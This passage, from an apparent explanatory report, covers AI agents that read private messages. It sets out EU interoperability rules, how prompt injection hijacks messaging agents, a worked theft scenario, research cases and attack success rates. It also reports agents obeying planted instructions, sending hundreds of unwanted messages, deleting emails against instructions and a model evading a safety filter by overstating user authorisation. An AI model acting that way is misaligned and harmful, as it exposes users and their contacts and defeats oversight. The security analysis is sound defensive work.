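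As an additional check, the Commission lets Google restrict four of the five features in the table to agents that have passed certification. The exception is ambient data, even though it includes the screen and the microphone, possibly because Android already lets ordinary apps record both with the user's permission. Google objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers do today.

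How much risk the decision adds depends on what people would otherwise do. Android users can already give an outside agent notification access or the accessibility permission. An official route with certification and a clear request for consent could be safer than these workarounds, but it will also be easier to use, so many more people may use it. The Commission wants this wider use, arguing that rival assistants cannot compete with Gemini without equally deep access.

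Google has to build most of this into Android 18, the next major version, and finish by 1 August 2027. That deadline covers all five features in the table. Only a function that lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at once has a later deadline, 1 August 2028. If Google adds something new to any of the 11 features, it must make it available to outside companies as soon as its own AI services get it. Google also has to cover Android phones from other manufacturers, such as Samsung, and may not pass the work on to them.

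Once these measures apply, an outside agent on Android will be able to work at both the reading and the acting level, so the complaint about private chats is partly right. But WhatsApp hands over nothing from its servers, and the agent sees only what is on the phone of someone who has installed it and consented. Ben is in a worse position, because the Commission describes consent from the phone's owner and sometimes from the app's developer, but not from the person who wrote the message. EU data protection law still applies to the agent's company.

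The July decision does not cover iPhones, and Apple has a separate dispute with the Commission over Siri AI. Apple's earlier obligations under Article 6(7) concern connected devices such as watches. The Commission's review lists nine features that Apple must open to such devices, and by December 2025 the features already included improved notifications. An iPhone notification can show the text of a message, so this could also send readable messages to another company's product, although the rule was not written for AI agents.

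### Data portability and rules elsewhere

Another part of the DMA, Article 6(9), could matter more as agents spread. It lets a user authorise another company to receive her data from a gatekeeper's service, continuously and free of charge. The duty covers data she has provided or generated through her own activity. Meta's servers hold no readable WhatsApp messages, so they have little chat data to pass on. It is less clear what the duty requires for the copies on Ana's phone. Her own messages fit the wording fairly well, but Ben's fit much less well because he wrote them. A chat with only Ana's side would be of limited use to an agent.

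In the Commission's consultation for its review, civil society organisations, small companies and business users widely supported extending interoperability duties, including to communication services and AI. The gatekeepers and their allies replied that such duties are expensive, that they raise security and privacy concerns, and that regulators overestimate the demand. The small number of apps connected to WhatsApp gives some support to the point about demand, but it is weak evidence about demand for agents, which people were linking to their accounts before any rule required platforms to allow it.

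Outside the EU, Japan has the closest equivalent to the Android measures. Its law on smartphone software has applied in full since December 2025. The law generally prohibits Apple and Google from denying other companies the operating-system functions that their own apps use, but the two companies may restrict access on grounds such as cybersecurity and privacy. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and has no counterpart to Article 7 for messaging apps.

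Britain leaves more to its regulator. The Competition and Markets Authority can write specific rules, including on interoperability, for companies it has given "strategic market status". It gave Apple and Google that status for their mobile platforms in October 2025. The United States has no federal law comparable to the DMA.

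## How can an incoming message take over an agent?

An incoming message can take over an agent because the agent's language model receives a stranger's message in the same form as its user's request, and nothing in the model guarantees that it won't follow instructions in that message. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, usually with someone other than the user as the attacker and the user as the victim. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules.

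### One stream of text

Suppose Ana asks her agent what she missed today. The model's context then contains the developer's instructions, her question and her unread messages, which include one from Ben, forty from the family group and one from a number she doesn't know.

The software joins all this end to end and splits it into tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses this as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the prompt describing the task, d is the outside data, and ‖ means the two are joined into one text. F has only one input, so there is no separate input for text that the model may read but must not follow as instructions.

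An instruction in the stranger's message can therefore affect the prediction just as Ana's question does. The model might ignore the instruction and write the summary, or it might produce a request to search Ana's other chats because the text so far makes that a likely next step. A tool request looks the same whoever prompted it, so the software then runs the search unless the developer has added checks.

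Developers label each part of the text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool results no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. When they labelled real users' messages to chatbots as tool results, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from the user, which shows that the way the text was written outweighed the label.

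This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to the user's words, and 70% of the time when it scored highest. Ye and colleagues argue that models which resist familiar attacks have mostly memorised what those attacks look like. They probed only four models, all much smaller than the leading ones, so larger models may be better at tracking where a command came from.

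Private messages are difficult for any model that identifies the source of a text by its style. When Ben writes to Ana, "Can you fetch Leo from school on Thursday at four?", his message reads just like a request from Ana to her agent. She may even want the agent to act on it by adding the school run to her calendar. A rule against acting on anything in a message would block some attacks, but it would also prevent much of what people want such an agent to do.

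### Why the cure for databases does not carry over

Older software had a similar weakness. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a school's website looks up pupils by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps get every pupil's record. This attack is called SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after it because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

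Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot, and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database then looks for a pupil with that name, even if the "name" is a valid SQL command. This works against new attacks because the database doesn't have to recognise them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison with SQL injection misleading. David C, one of its technical directors, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison encourages developers to expect an equivalent fix. Programmers can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database because the database handles them differently, but a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Developers try to add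 the distinction afterwards with labels and special training. These can make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever rule them out completely.

David C prefers to compare an AI system to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Ana's agent can open her chat with Ben, which the stranger cannot do directly. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". David C suggests judging how bad an attack could be by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In Ana's case, the stranger could search her messages and write to her friends.

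The argument applies to the model, but not to the program that runs its tools. That program is ordinary software, and it can block a message no matter what the model produces.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that reads and sends messages meets all of them:

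- **Access to private data.** The agent can search Ana's message history, which contains door codes, addresses and plans, as well as the login codes that banks and websites send by text.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** The same inbox contains messages from anyone who has her number.
- **A way to send data out.** The agent can write to people, including the attacker.

Willison was particularly worried about users who connect tools from different makers and create this combination without noticing. A messaging agent can have it from the start. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes an extension that gives Claude, the company's AI assistant, two tools for reading messages, one for searching contacts and one for sending messages. OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages can also read and send messages.

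Removing any one condition would prevent this kind of theft, but each is hard to give up in a messaging agent. The agent needs access to private data to find Ben's message, and it has to take in untrusted content to read new messages from people Ana doesn't know. The ability to send messages is the easiest to remove, but Ana would then have to send every reply herself, and the agent might still have other ways to leak data.

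An attacker can also do harm without taking private data out of the chat. A planted instruction could make an acting agent tell Ben that Ana can't fetch Leo after all. This attack requires untrusted content and the ability to send messages.

### What is different about messages

An attacker who has Ana's number can easily put text in her inbox, whereas an agent that browses the web meets a hostile page only if something leads it there. Email has the same weakness as messaging. When Ana asks for a summary, the message enters the model's context even if she never opens or answers it. A notification alone may be enough. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that attackers could hijack Google's Gemini this way.

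Some everyday requests require an agent to read strangers' messages. For example, MacRumors reports that OpenAI suggests using its plugin to find potential spam for the user to delete. To do this, ChatGPT has to read the messages most likely to come from someone hostile.

People judge a message partly by who sent it. They would probably ignore a stranger who asked for a door code, but an agent might not. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a user who asks the OpenClaw agent to read their Telegram messages and list what they need to do. The company warns that the agent will treat a malicious link from an unknown sender like a message from family.

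Telling the model who sent each message should help, but a message from a familiar name can still be unsafe. An attacker who has taken over a contact's account can write under that contact's name. A real contact might also forward a recipe or a neighbourhood warning without noticing the instructions inside it.

Groups make this worse, since an agent that trusts a group trusts everyone in it. Ana may know only half the parents in Leo's class group, and anyone who gets in can post instructions that every member's agent will read. If one of those agents can post messages, it could pass them on to other groups.

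The victim may not see the harmful text. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes instructions hidden in objects attached to a message, where the agent reads them.

Some agents don't accept messages from strangers. By default on most channels, OpenClaw sends an unknown sender a pairing code and doesn't process the message unless the owner approves that sender. Claude Code uses a list of allowed senders and silently drops messages from everyone else. These checks control who can talk to the agent in its own chat, but they don't make the other content it reads safe. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* explains that prompt injection can also come from web pages, emails and attachments. If Ana asks her agent to go through her personal inbox, for example, an email there could contain an injection.

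### How the data gets out

The simplest way to get stolen information out is to have the agent reply to the attacker, who has already opened a conversation with Ana. Sending messages is a normal part of the agent's job, so the theft can look like ordinary use. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the platform can't see that the reply contains a door code.

Data can also leak through a web address, even if the agent has no tool for sending messages. An address may contain extra text after the site's name, and the site's server normally records the whole address requested. An attacker can therefore try to make the model put private data in an address on the attacker's site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may never notice the request, because it can happen in the background, for example when software loads an image. OpenAI has given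 ChatGPT a safeguard against this leak.

Messaging apps can load such an address without anyone clicking on it. Many show a preview of a link, with the page's title and a picture, which software has to fetch from the site. If the agent writes a message containing the attacker's link, that request can send the data to the attacker. Without a preview, the user would typically have to click the link before any data leaked. Willison (2024) discussed the danger of link previews for chatbots in the workplace app Slack. Since then, the security company PromptArmor has tested combinations of agents and messaging apps and found that OpenClaw used through Telegram was exposed by default.

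So an agent can leak data even if it only writes to Ana. The app might preview a link in the agent's answer to her, and the attacker would get the data without receiving any message.

Willison considers the ways to leak private data almost limitless, because any tool that contacts an outside service might work. An agent can put the data in a note on a calendar invitation to a guest, or in a web search query. It can also trick the user into sending the data. If a hijacked agent writes in a summary that the school needs the door code confirmed at a certain number, Ana may send it herself.

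### Instructions that stay behind

A planted instruction that the agent ignores at first may still work later. It stays in Ana's message history, and a search months later may bring it into the context again. The model might follow it then, since models do not respond identically every time.

An agent with memory may save information from an incoming message for later use. Suppose a stranger's message leads the agent to save a note that a certain number belongs to Ana's building manager, who should receive any new access codes. In later sessions, the software adds this note to the model's context, possibly without any sign that it came from a stranger. The model could then read the note as something Ana told it.

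Memory also lets an attacker spread the steps of a theft over time. The agent might read the stranger's message on Monday, when it has no access to anything private, and find the door code on Thursday. A check on either conversation alone could miss the connection. Users therefore need to be able to inspect and delete both the messages an agent has read and what it remembers.

### A stranger writes to Ana

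The following attack assumes that Ana uses an acting agent, which can read all her chats and send messages without asking her first.

1. On Wednesday morning, Ana gets a message from an unknown number. It looks like a delivery notice, but part of it is addressed to AI agents and asks for any access codes in the user's recent chats.
2. She doesn't open it. At lunch she asks her agent to summarise her unread messages.
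3. The agent's software adds the unread messages to the model's context, including the stranger's.
4. The model follows the planted instruction and requests a search for codes. The software finds Ben's message about Leo in a different chat and adds that too.
5. The model requests a reply to the stranger containing Ben's message, and the software sends it from Ana's account.
6. The model writes an ordinary summary, which mentions a delivery notice.

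The stranger now has a door code, a child's first name and the time when someone will pick him up from school. The stranger didn't need to know that Ben existed, because the agent did the searching. An attacker could send the same message to thousands of phone numbers and would only need it to work on a few. Every message could have stayed encrypted in transit, including the one that sent the door code to the stranger.

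If the agent had to ask before sending, Ana could stop the attack at step 5. She would probably refuse to send a door code to an unknown number, but she might approve a reply to someone she knows without checking it closely. This safeguard also works only if the approval prompt appears. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that certain tasks can disable the prompt in its Messages plugin.

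With a reading agent, the first four steps could still happen, but the agent has no tool for sending the reply. If it can write only to Ana, Ben's code may appear in her summary, where the stranger can't see it. The code could still leak if the agent can open web addresses, or if the summary contains a link that an app previews automatically. A "read-only" limit is therefore reliable only if someone has checked these other routes. The stranger could also use the summary to mislead Ana, for instance by making it say that Ben had moved the pickup to five o'clock. She might believe this more readily from her own agent than from an unknown number.

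With an own-chat agent, the attack fails at step 3 because the stranger's message is in a chat that the agent can't open. Ana could still expose the agent to the message by pasting it into the agent's chat to ask whether the delivery is real. The model would then receive the planted instruction, but it would have Ben's message only if she had pasted that in too or the agent had kept it from an earlier session. What the stranger could get would depend on the agent's other tools. If the agent can also read and send Ana's email, a stranger can attack it by email instead of WhatsApp. That attack could expose everything in her mailbox, but not her WhatsApp chat with Ben.

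## What have attacks and incidents shown so far?

Researchers have taken over several well-known agents by sending them a message, an email or a calendar invitation. They mostly attacked test accounts, so their work shows what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. The risk measured in laboratory tests has fallen quickly, but it depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

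### Attacks through messages

An attack much like the one on Ana worked in April 2025. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs researchers connected Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, to WhatsApp through a connector that could list chats and send messages. They then sent the account a message with instructions planted in it, which the agent read when it listed the chats. The next time the agent sent a message, it sent it to the researchers' number and included the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

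The researchers' message had to imitate the connector's format for returning chats, so a real attacker would need to know or guess which connector the victim used. The researchers obtained contacts but not whole conversations, and they gave no success rate. Invariant Labs also sells protection against such attacks, although it published enough detail for others to check the result.

In another experiment, the same researchers did get the chat history. This time the user had installed a second connector, which the attackers controlled and which offered a daily piece of trivia. Its description looked harmless when the user approved it, but changed the second time the program started. The new description contained instructions for the agent to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages and include the chats it had already loaded. The description alone misled the agent, which never had to use the trivia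 tool. Invariant Labs found this easier than the attack by message, possibly because developers train models to give tool descriptions more authority than tool results.

Cursor asked the user to approve each message before sending it, but the approval window showed the recipient only as a phone number. The text looked like a short greeting because the stolen data was further to the right, where the user would see it only by scrolling sideways. If Ana's agent had a window like this, she could approve what looked like a "Hi" to Ben and send her chats to a stranger.

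Fadilpašić, Imperva and PromptArmor reported attacks through notifications, attached objects and link previews. Each attack used a different part of a messaging app, so a defence against one would not necessarily stop the others.

OpenClaw, the target in two of those reports, has also had more ordinary flaws. In early 2026 the security company depthfirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of someone's OpenClaw agent and the accounts it could use. An update fixed the bug, which was in OpenClaw's control panel. Prompt injection has no single bug to fix, so similar attacks can return after a repair, as happened with calendar invitations.

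### Attacks through email and calendars

Researchers have used emails and calendar invitations, which strangers can send as easily as private messages, to test attacks on products that companies and consumers were already using.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, files and Teams chats. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot then put confidential information into the address of an image, and the browser sent that information to the attacker when it loaded the image.

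EchoLeak didn't require the employee to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email. That is a weak safeguard, because people use an assistant to ask such questions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes the attack as needing no user interaction, which leaves out this step.

EchoLeak got past both Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its limits on links to outside sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and said it had found no affected customers. The attack therefore showed that data theft was possible in a finished product with several defences, but not that criminals had exploited the flaw.

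Two months later, Nassi, Cohen and Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini. They sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions in its text. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and could then misuse its other tools. In different versions of the attack, it deleted calendar entries, leaked information from emails, started a video call and operated a home's lights and boiler. In some versions, Gemini acted only after a later, harmless remark from the user, which made the cause harder to notice.

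The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, based on how easy and how damaging they judged each attack to be. This does not mean that 73% of attempts succeeded. The researchers had told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google responded by improving its detection of planted instructions, handling links more strictly and asking for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Google knew of no real attacks that had used the method.

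In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed that attackers could still use calendar invitations to leak private data. Its researchers planted instructions in an invitation. When the user asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule, Gemini followed the instructions and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in some workplace calendars. Google fixed this as well. The attack worked without a link or a message to the attacker, which supports Willison's view that almost any tool that reaches other people can leak data.

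Microsoft and Google could fix these products centrally once researchers had told them about the attacks. Ana has linked an agent to WhatsApp through an unofficial connector, and different companies or developers may make the model, the agent and the connector. If one of them fixes a flaw, she may still be running an old version of another's software.

### Messages that spread themselves

An agent that reads and sends messages might also pass an attack on to other agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a worm they called Morris II. They built an email assistant and sent it a message that made the model repeat the planted instructions in its reply. The reply carried the instructions to the next user, whose assistant could do the same. The researchers used this method to send spam and extract personal data from emails. The experiment shows how such a worm could work,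 but it is weak evidence of how likely an outbreak is today, because it used the researchers' own assistant in a laboratory and models that are now long out of date.

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger built on the idea by demonstrating AgentHopper, a program that could spread among several companies' coding agents through shared code. It used flaws that those companies had already fixed. In October 2026, Cross reported that OpenAI's security testers had also come across self-replication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model engages with messages from outside agents when it should not.

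Whether a self-spreading message keeps spreading or dies out depends on how many new victims each victim produces. That is roughly the number of people an agent writes to, times the share of them who use an agent that can both read and send messages, times the chance that the attack works. If Ana's agent forwards the message to 200 contacts, 5% of them have such an agent, and the attack works on 2% of those, each victim produces an average of 0.2 new ones and the outbreak soon ends. If half of the contacts had such agents, the average would be 2, and the attack would keep growing until it ran out of suitable contacts or someone stopped it.

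The figures in this example are invented, but they show that an attack can become much more dangerous as more people use agents, even if the models get no worse. Limiting how many people an agent can write to without approval would directly reduce the first number, as would keeping it out of large groups like the one for Leo's class.

### How often do attacks succeed?

AI companies publish some attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published unusually detailed results in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the testing used a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that people had written for public competitions and that tended to work on more than one model. The benchmark has 37 scenarios, including attempts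 to steal private data, destroy data and make unwanted payments.

Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to report in its system card. Anthropic's models had no protections aimed specifically at prompt injection during the tests, while the other companies' public services may have had them, so this difference did not favour Claude.

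Attackers' success depended heavily on how the agent worked. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 controlled a computer through its screen, but only 0.3% of the time in coding tasks and 0.0% when it used software tools. On this evidence, an agent that reads WhatsApp through a connector may be harder to hijack than one that opens the app and looks at the screen. But the published results do not include separate figures for private messages, and a successful attack through a connector can still expose a whole account.

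AI agents' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a Gray Swan test broke through that model's defences 4.7% of the time with one strong attack and 33.6% of the time within ten. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent controlled a screen, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. By September, an attacker with 200 attempts in each of 14 screen-control scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of them. The tests were not identical, but changes in testing alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

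The table gives results from tests run without special protection against injection. Some figures are success rates across all attempts or attacks, and others count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
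| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | 15 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 10 per scenario | 10 of 110 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Screen control | 200 per scenario | 2 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |
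| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 38 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |

The success rate in the last row is much higher than those above it. In that test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. An older version succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. A new version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the scenarios it attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up so well. Even so, the result shows that a model that resists most known attacks can be much more vulnerable to a better attacker.

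Every successful attack in that test was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possibly about hacking. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826. A user's security therefore depends on which model handles the message, and that may not be the one named in the app.

A change in the benchmark can change a model's score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% failure rate within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. In the later results for Fable 5.1, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. Comparing the 2.0% with another model's score on the new version would therefore be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus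 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

OpenAI has published fewer figures of this kind. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test that used known attacks on connections to other services. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of tasks and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. VentureBeat found no published prompt injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

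OpenAI's later results show that the source of an attack matters. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in October 2026, but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads private messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap for an earlier model. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks and Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate for a single attempt do not show which model is safer, because the companies used different attacks.

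All these rates come from models that now have successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. Google now has Gemini 4. The newer models may well resist more attacks, but the older models' scores can't show whether they do.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

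A low chance of success may not protect Ana if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each hostile message has a 1% chance of taking over her agent, regardless of the earlier results. Each message has a 99% chance of failing, so the chance that 100 messages all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of just under 10%, and 300 attempts give about 95%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 9.5%, but an attacker with nearly 700 attempts would still have a 50% chance.

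Real attack attempts are often not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% of the time within 100. The Decoder reported actual rates of 33.6% and 63%. The older Shade attacker's results for Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine remained unbroken.

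This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that one agent in 100 always obeys a particular message and the other 99 never do. Sending Ana that message 100 times would then work no better than sending it once, because she would be either vulnerable from the start or safe from that attack.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and write a better message. Ana could block the number after a few strange messages, but the attacker could switch to another number, and any old messages left in her history could still work later.

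The calculation is simpler when an attacker messages many people once each. If the average chance of success is 1%, messaging 10,000 people with suitable agents should produce about 100 victims, and at 0.1%, about ten. These expected numbers are the same whether or not the attempts are independent. A mass attack can therefore be worthwhile even when the risk to each person is low, particularly because each extra message costs the attacker almost nothing.

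An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and what counts as a success. In a browser test, Anthropic gave one attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate is the share of individual attacks that worked. The chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher.

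### Outside the laboratory

Some companies already use planted instructions to try to influence agents outside research laboratories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 examples from 31 companies over 60 days. The companies had added instructions to "summarise with AI" links. Clicking one opened an assistant with a ready-made prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. This was closer to dishonest marketing than to theft, but it used the same weakness in an agent's memory that could make Ana's agent trust a false building manager. Microsoft's count covers attempts and doesn't measure how many assistants obeyed.

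No study has measured how often attackers target ordinary people who let agents read their messages. Researchers would need to know how many people use such agents, how many hostile messages reach the agents, and how many of those messages work. Hostile messages are hard to count under end-to-end encryption because the platform cannot scan them, and victims may not notice a theft. The rates in system cards do not show how often people are attacked, because they cover only cases where an agent has already encountered an attack.

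Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs organisations $5.89 million on average. The estimate doesn't measure how likely Ana is to suffer a breach, or the harm to Ben if someone steals his door code.

Agents have also caused damage without being attacked. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the software engineer Chris Boyd had given OpenClaw access to iMessage. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to other contacts. It already had permission to send messages, and nothing limited how many it sent.

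Another OpenClaw user, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar loss of control that month. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but then started deleting emails from the real one. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Yue said that the larger inbox had filled the model's context window, and that the software had dropped the instruction to wait when it shortened the text.

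These two accounts cannot show how common such failures are, but they suggest that Ana should not rely on a chat instruction as her only safeguard. If the agent's software requires approval before every deletion or message, that rule does not depend on the model retaining it. Read-only access would also have prevented both incidents.

Models also sometimes get around restrictions when no attacker is involved. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Fable 5.1, it found the model doing this in pursuit of a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In some cases, the model worked around a safety filter by overstating what the user had authorised. The rate may differ on messaging platforms, where people use agents differently from Anthropic's staff. Even a low rate matters because an agent can produce many outputs in a day, and a single mistake by an agent with permission to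 message all of a user's contacts could reach many people.

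## Is a conversation still end-to-end encrypted when one person's agent reads it?

If Ana's agent runs in the cloud, it sends Ben's words to an outside company even when it makes no mistakes and nobody attacks it. Their conversation is still end-to-end encrypted in the sense that Ben's message was encrypted all the way to Ana's phone. But people usually take the phrase to mean that only the participants can read a conversation, and that is no longer true.

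### Two readings of one promise

On the narrow reading, end-to-end encryption protects a message only until it is delivered, and the recipient decides what to do with it afterwards. Knodel and colleagues say that a user who copies a message into a chatbot does not violate the encryption's confidentiality guarantee. Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages a "human trust problem" more than a technology problem. On this view, recipients could always have taken screenshots and stored them with any cloud company, so the sender's privacy depends on whether the recipient respects it.

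On the broad reading, end-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation end up reading it. People choose an encrypted app to keep outsiders from reading their messages, and an AI company is an outsider no matter how it gained access.

The two sides agree about the technology, but calling a conversation end-to-end encrypted can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive claims about encryption. Zoom settled such a case after advertising end-to-end encryption that did not protect all its video calls. From this and similar cases, Knodel and colleagues conclude that an app marketed as end-to-end encrypted must have the protection on by default and keep it on throughout the handling of the data. This requirement is a problem for a messaging company that builds a cloud assistant into people's chats. It is much less of a problem for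 Apple if Ana installs OpenAI's plugin, because Apple's claim about iMessage does not cover software she adds herself.

Research on users doesn't settle which reading they have in mind. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 people and found that most did not understand the basic idea of end-to-end encryption. Knodel and colleagues cite other research showing that very few people read privacy policies, and that people overestimate how far the law protects them and underestimate what small disclosures can reveal over time. These findings make it unlikely that Ben has worked out what happens to his message after it arrives, although they are not about messaging agents.

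### Whittaker's argument

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, has made the best-known case that agents undo the protection encryption gives. Agents need access to a user's contacts and messages, and Whittaker argues that this access gives criminals and spy agencies a new target, which "really nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *Signal’s president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet’s security*).

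Signal cannot solve this alone, because other companies control the operating systems its app runs on and are building agents into them. The Star reported that Whittaker calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the app and the operating system. An app normally keeps its data separate from other software, but an agent with enough permissions can access that data.

Whittaker also argues that the benefits are too small to justify the risk. She says companies are taking it because they have spent so much on AI infrastructure and need to keep impressing investors, and that some of their releases bypass their own security teams. By June 2026, she was calling agentic systems such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*).

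The claim about attacks has good support, since Invariant Labs took contacts and chat history from WhatsApp through an agent without breaking the encryption. But Whittaker's remark that encryption "no longer matters" in such a case goes too far. Without encryption, one break-in at a messaging company could expose everyone's messages, whereas an attacker who hijacks Ana's agent gets only what Ana can read and has to attack the next person separately. Encryption therefore still makes mass surveillance much harder, unless an agent's maker stores many users' chats in one place and creates a new central target.

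"Backdoor" is also only partly accurate. The word usually means a way in that the owner doesn't know about, but Ana chose her agent. It fits Ben's position better, since he didn't agree to the agent and can't see it.

Whittaker's argument is weakest on the benefits. Nolan found that demand was mixed, with some interest in translation and summaries, whereas Whittaker said, "No one wants AI in their messaging app." Some people have even connected agents to WhatsApp at the risk of losing their accounts.

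Most of the argument applies to Gemini and Siri as much as to outside agents. It is a reason to limit what any agent can access, but it does little to justify a platform keeping out rivals while giving its own assistant the same access.

### The dispute over ChatGPT and Apple Messages

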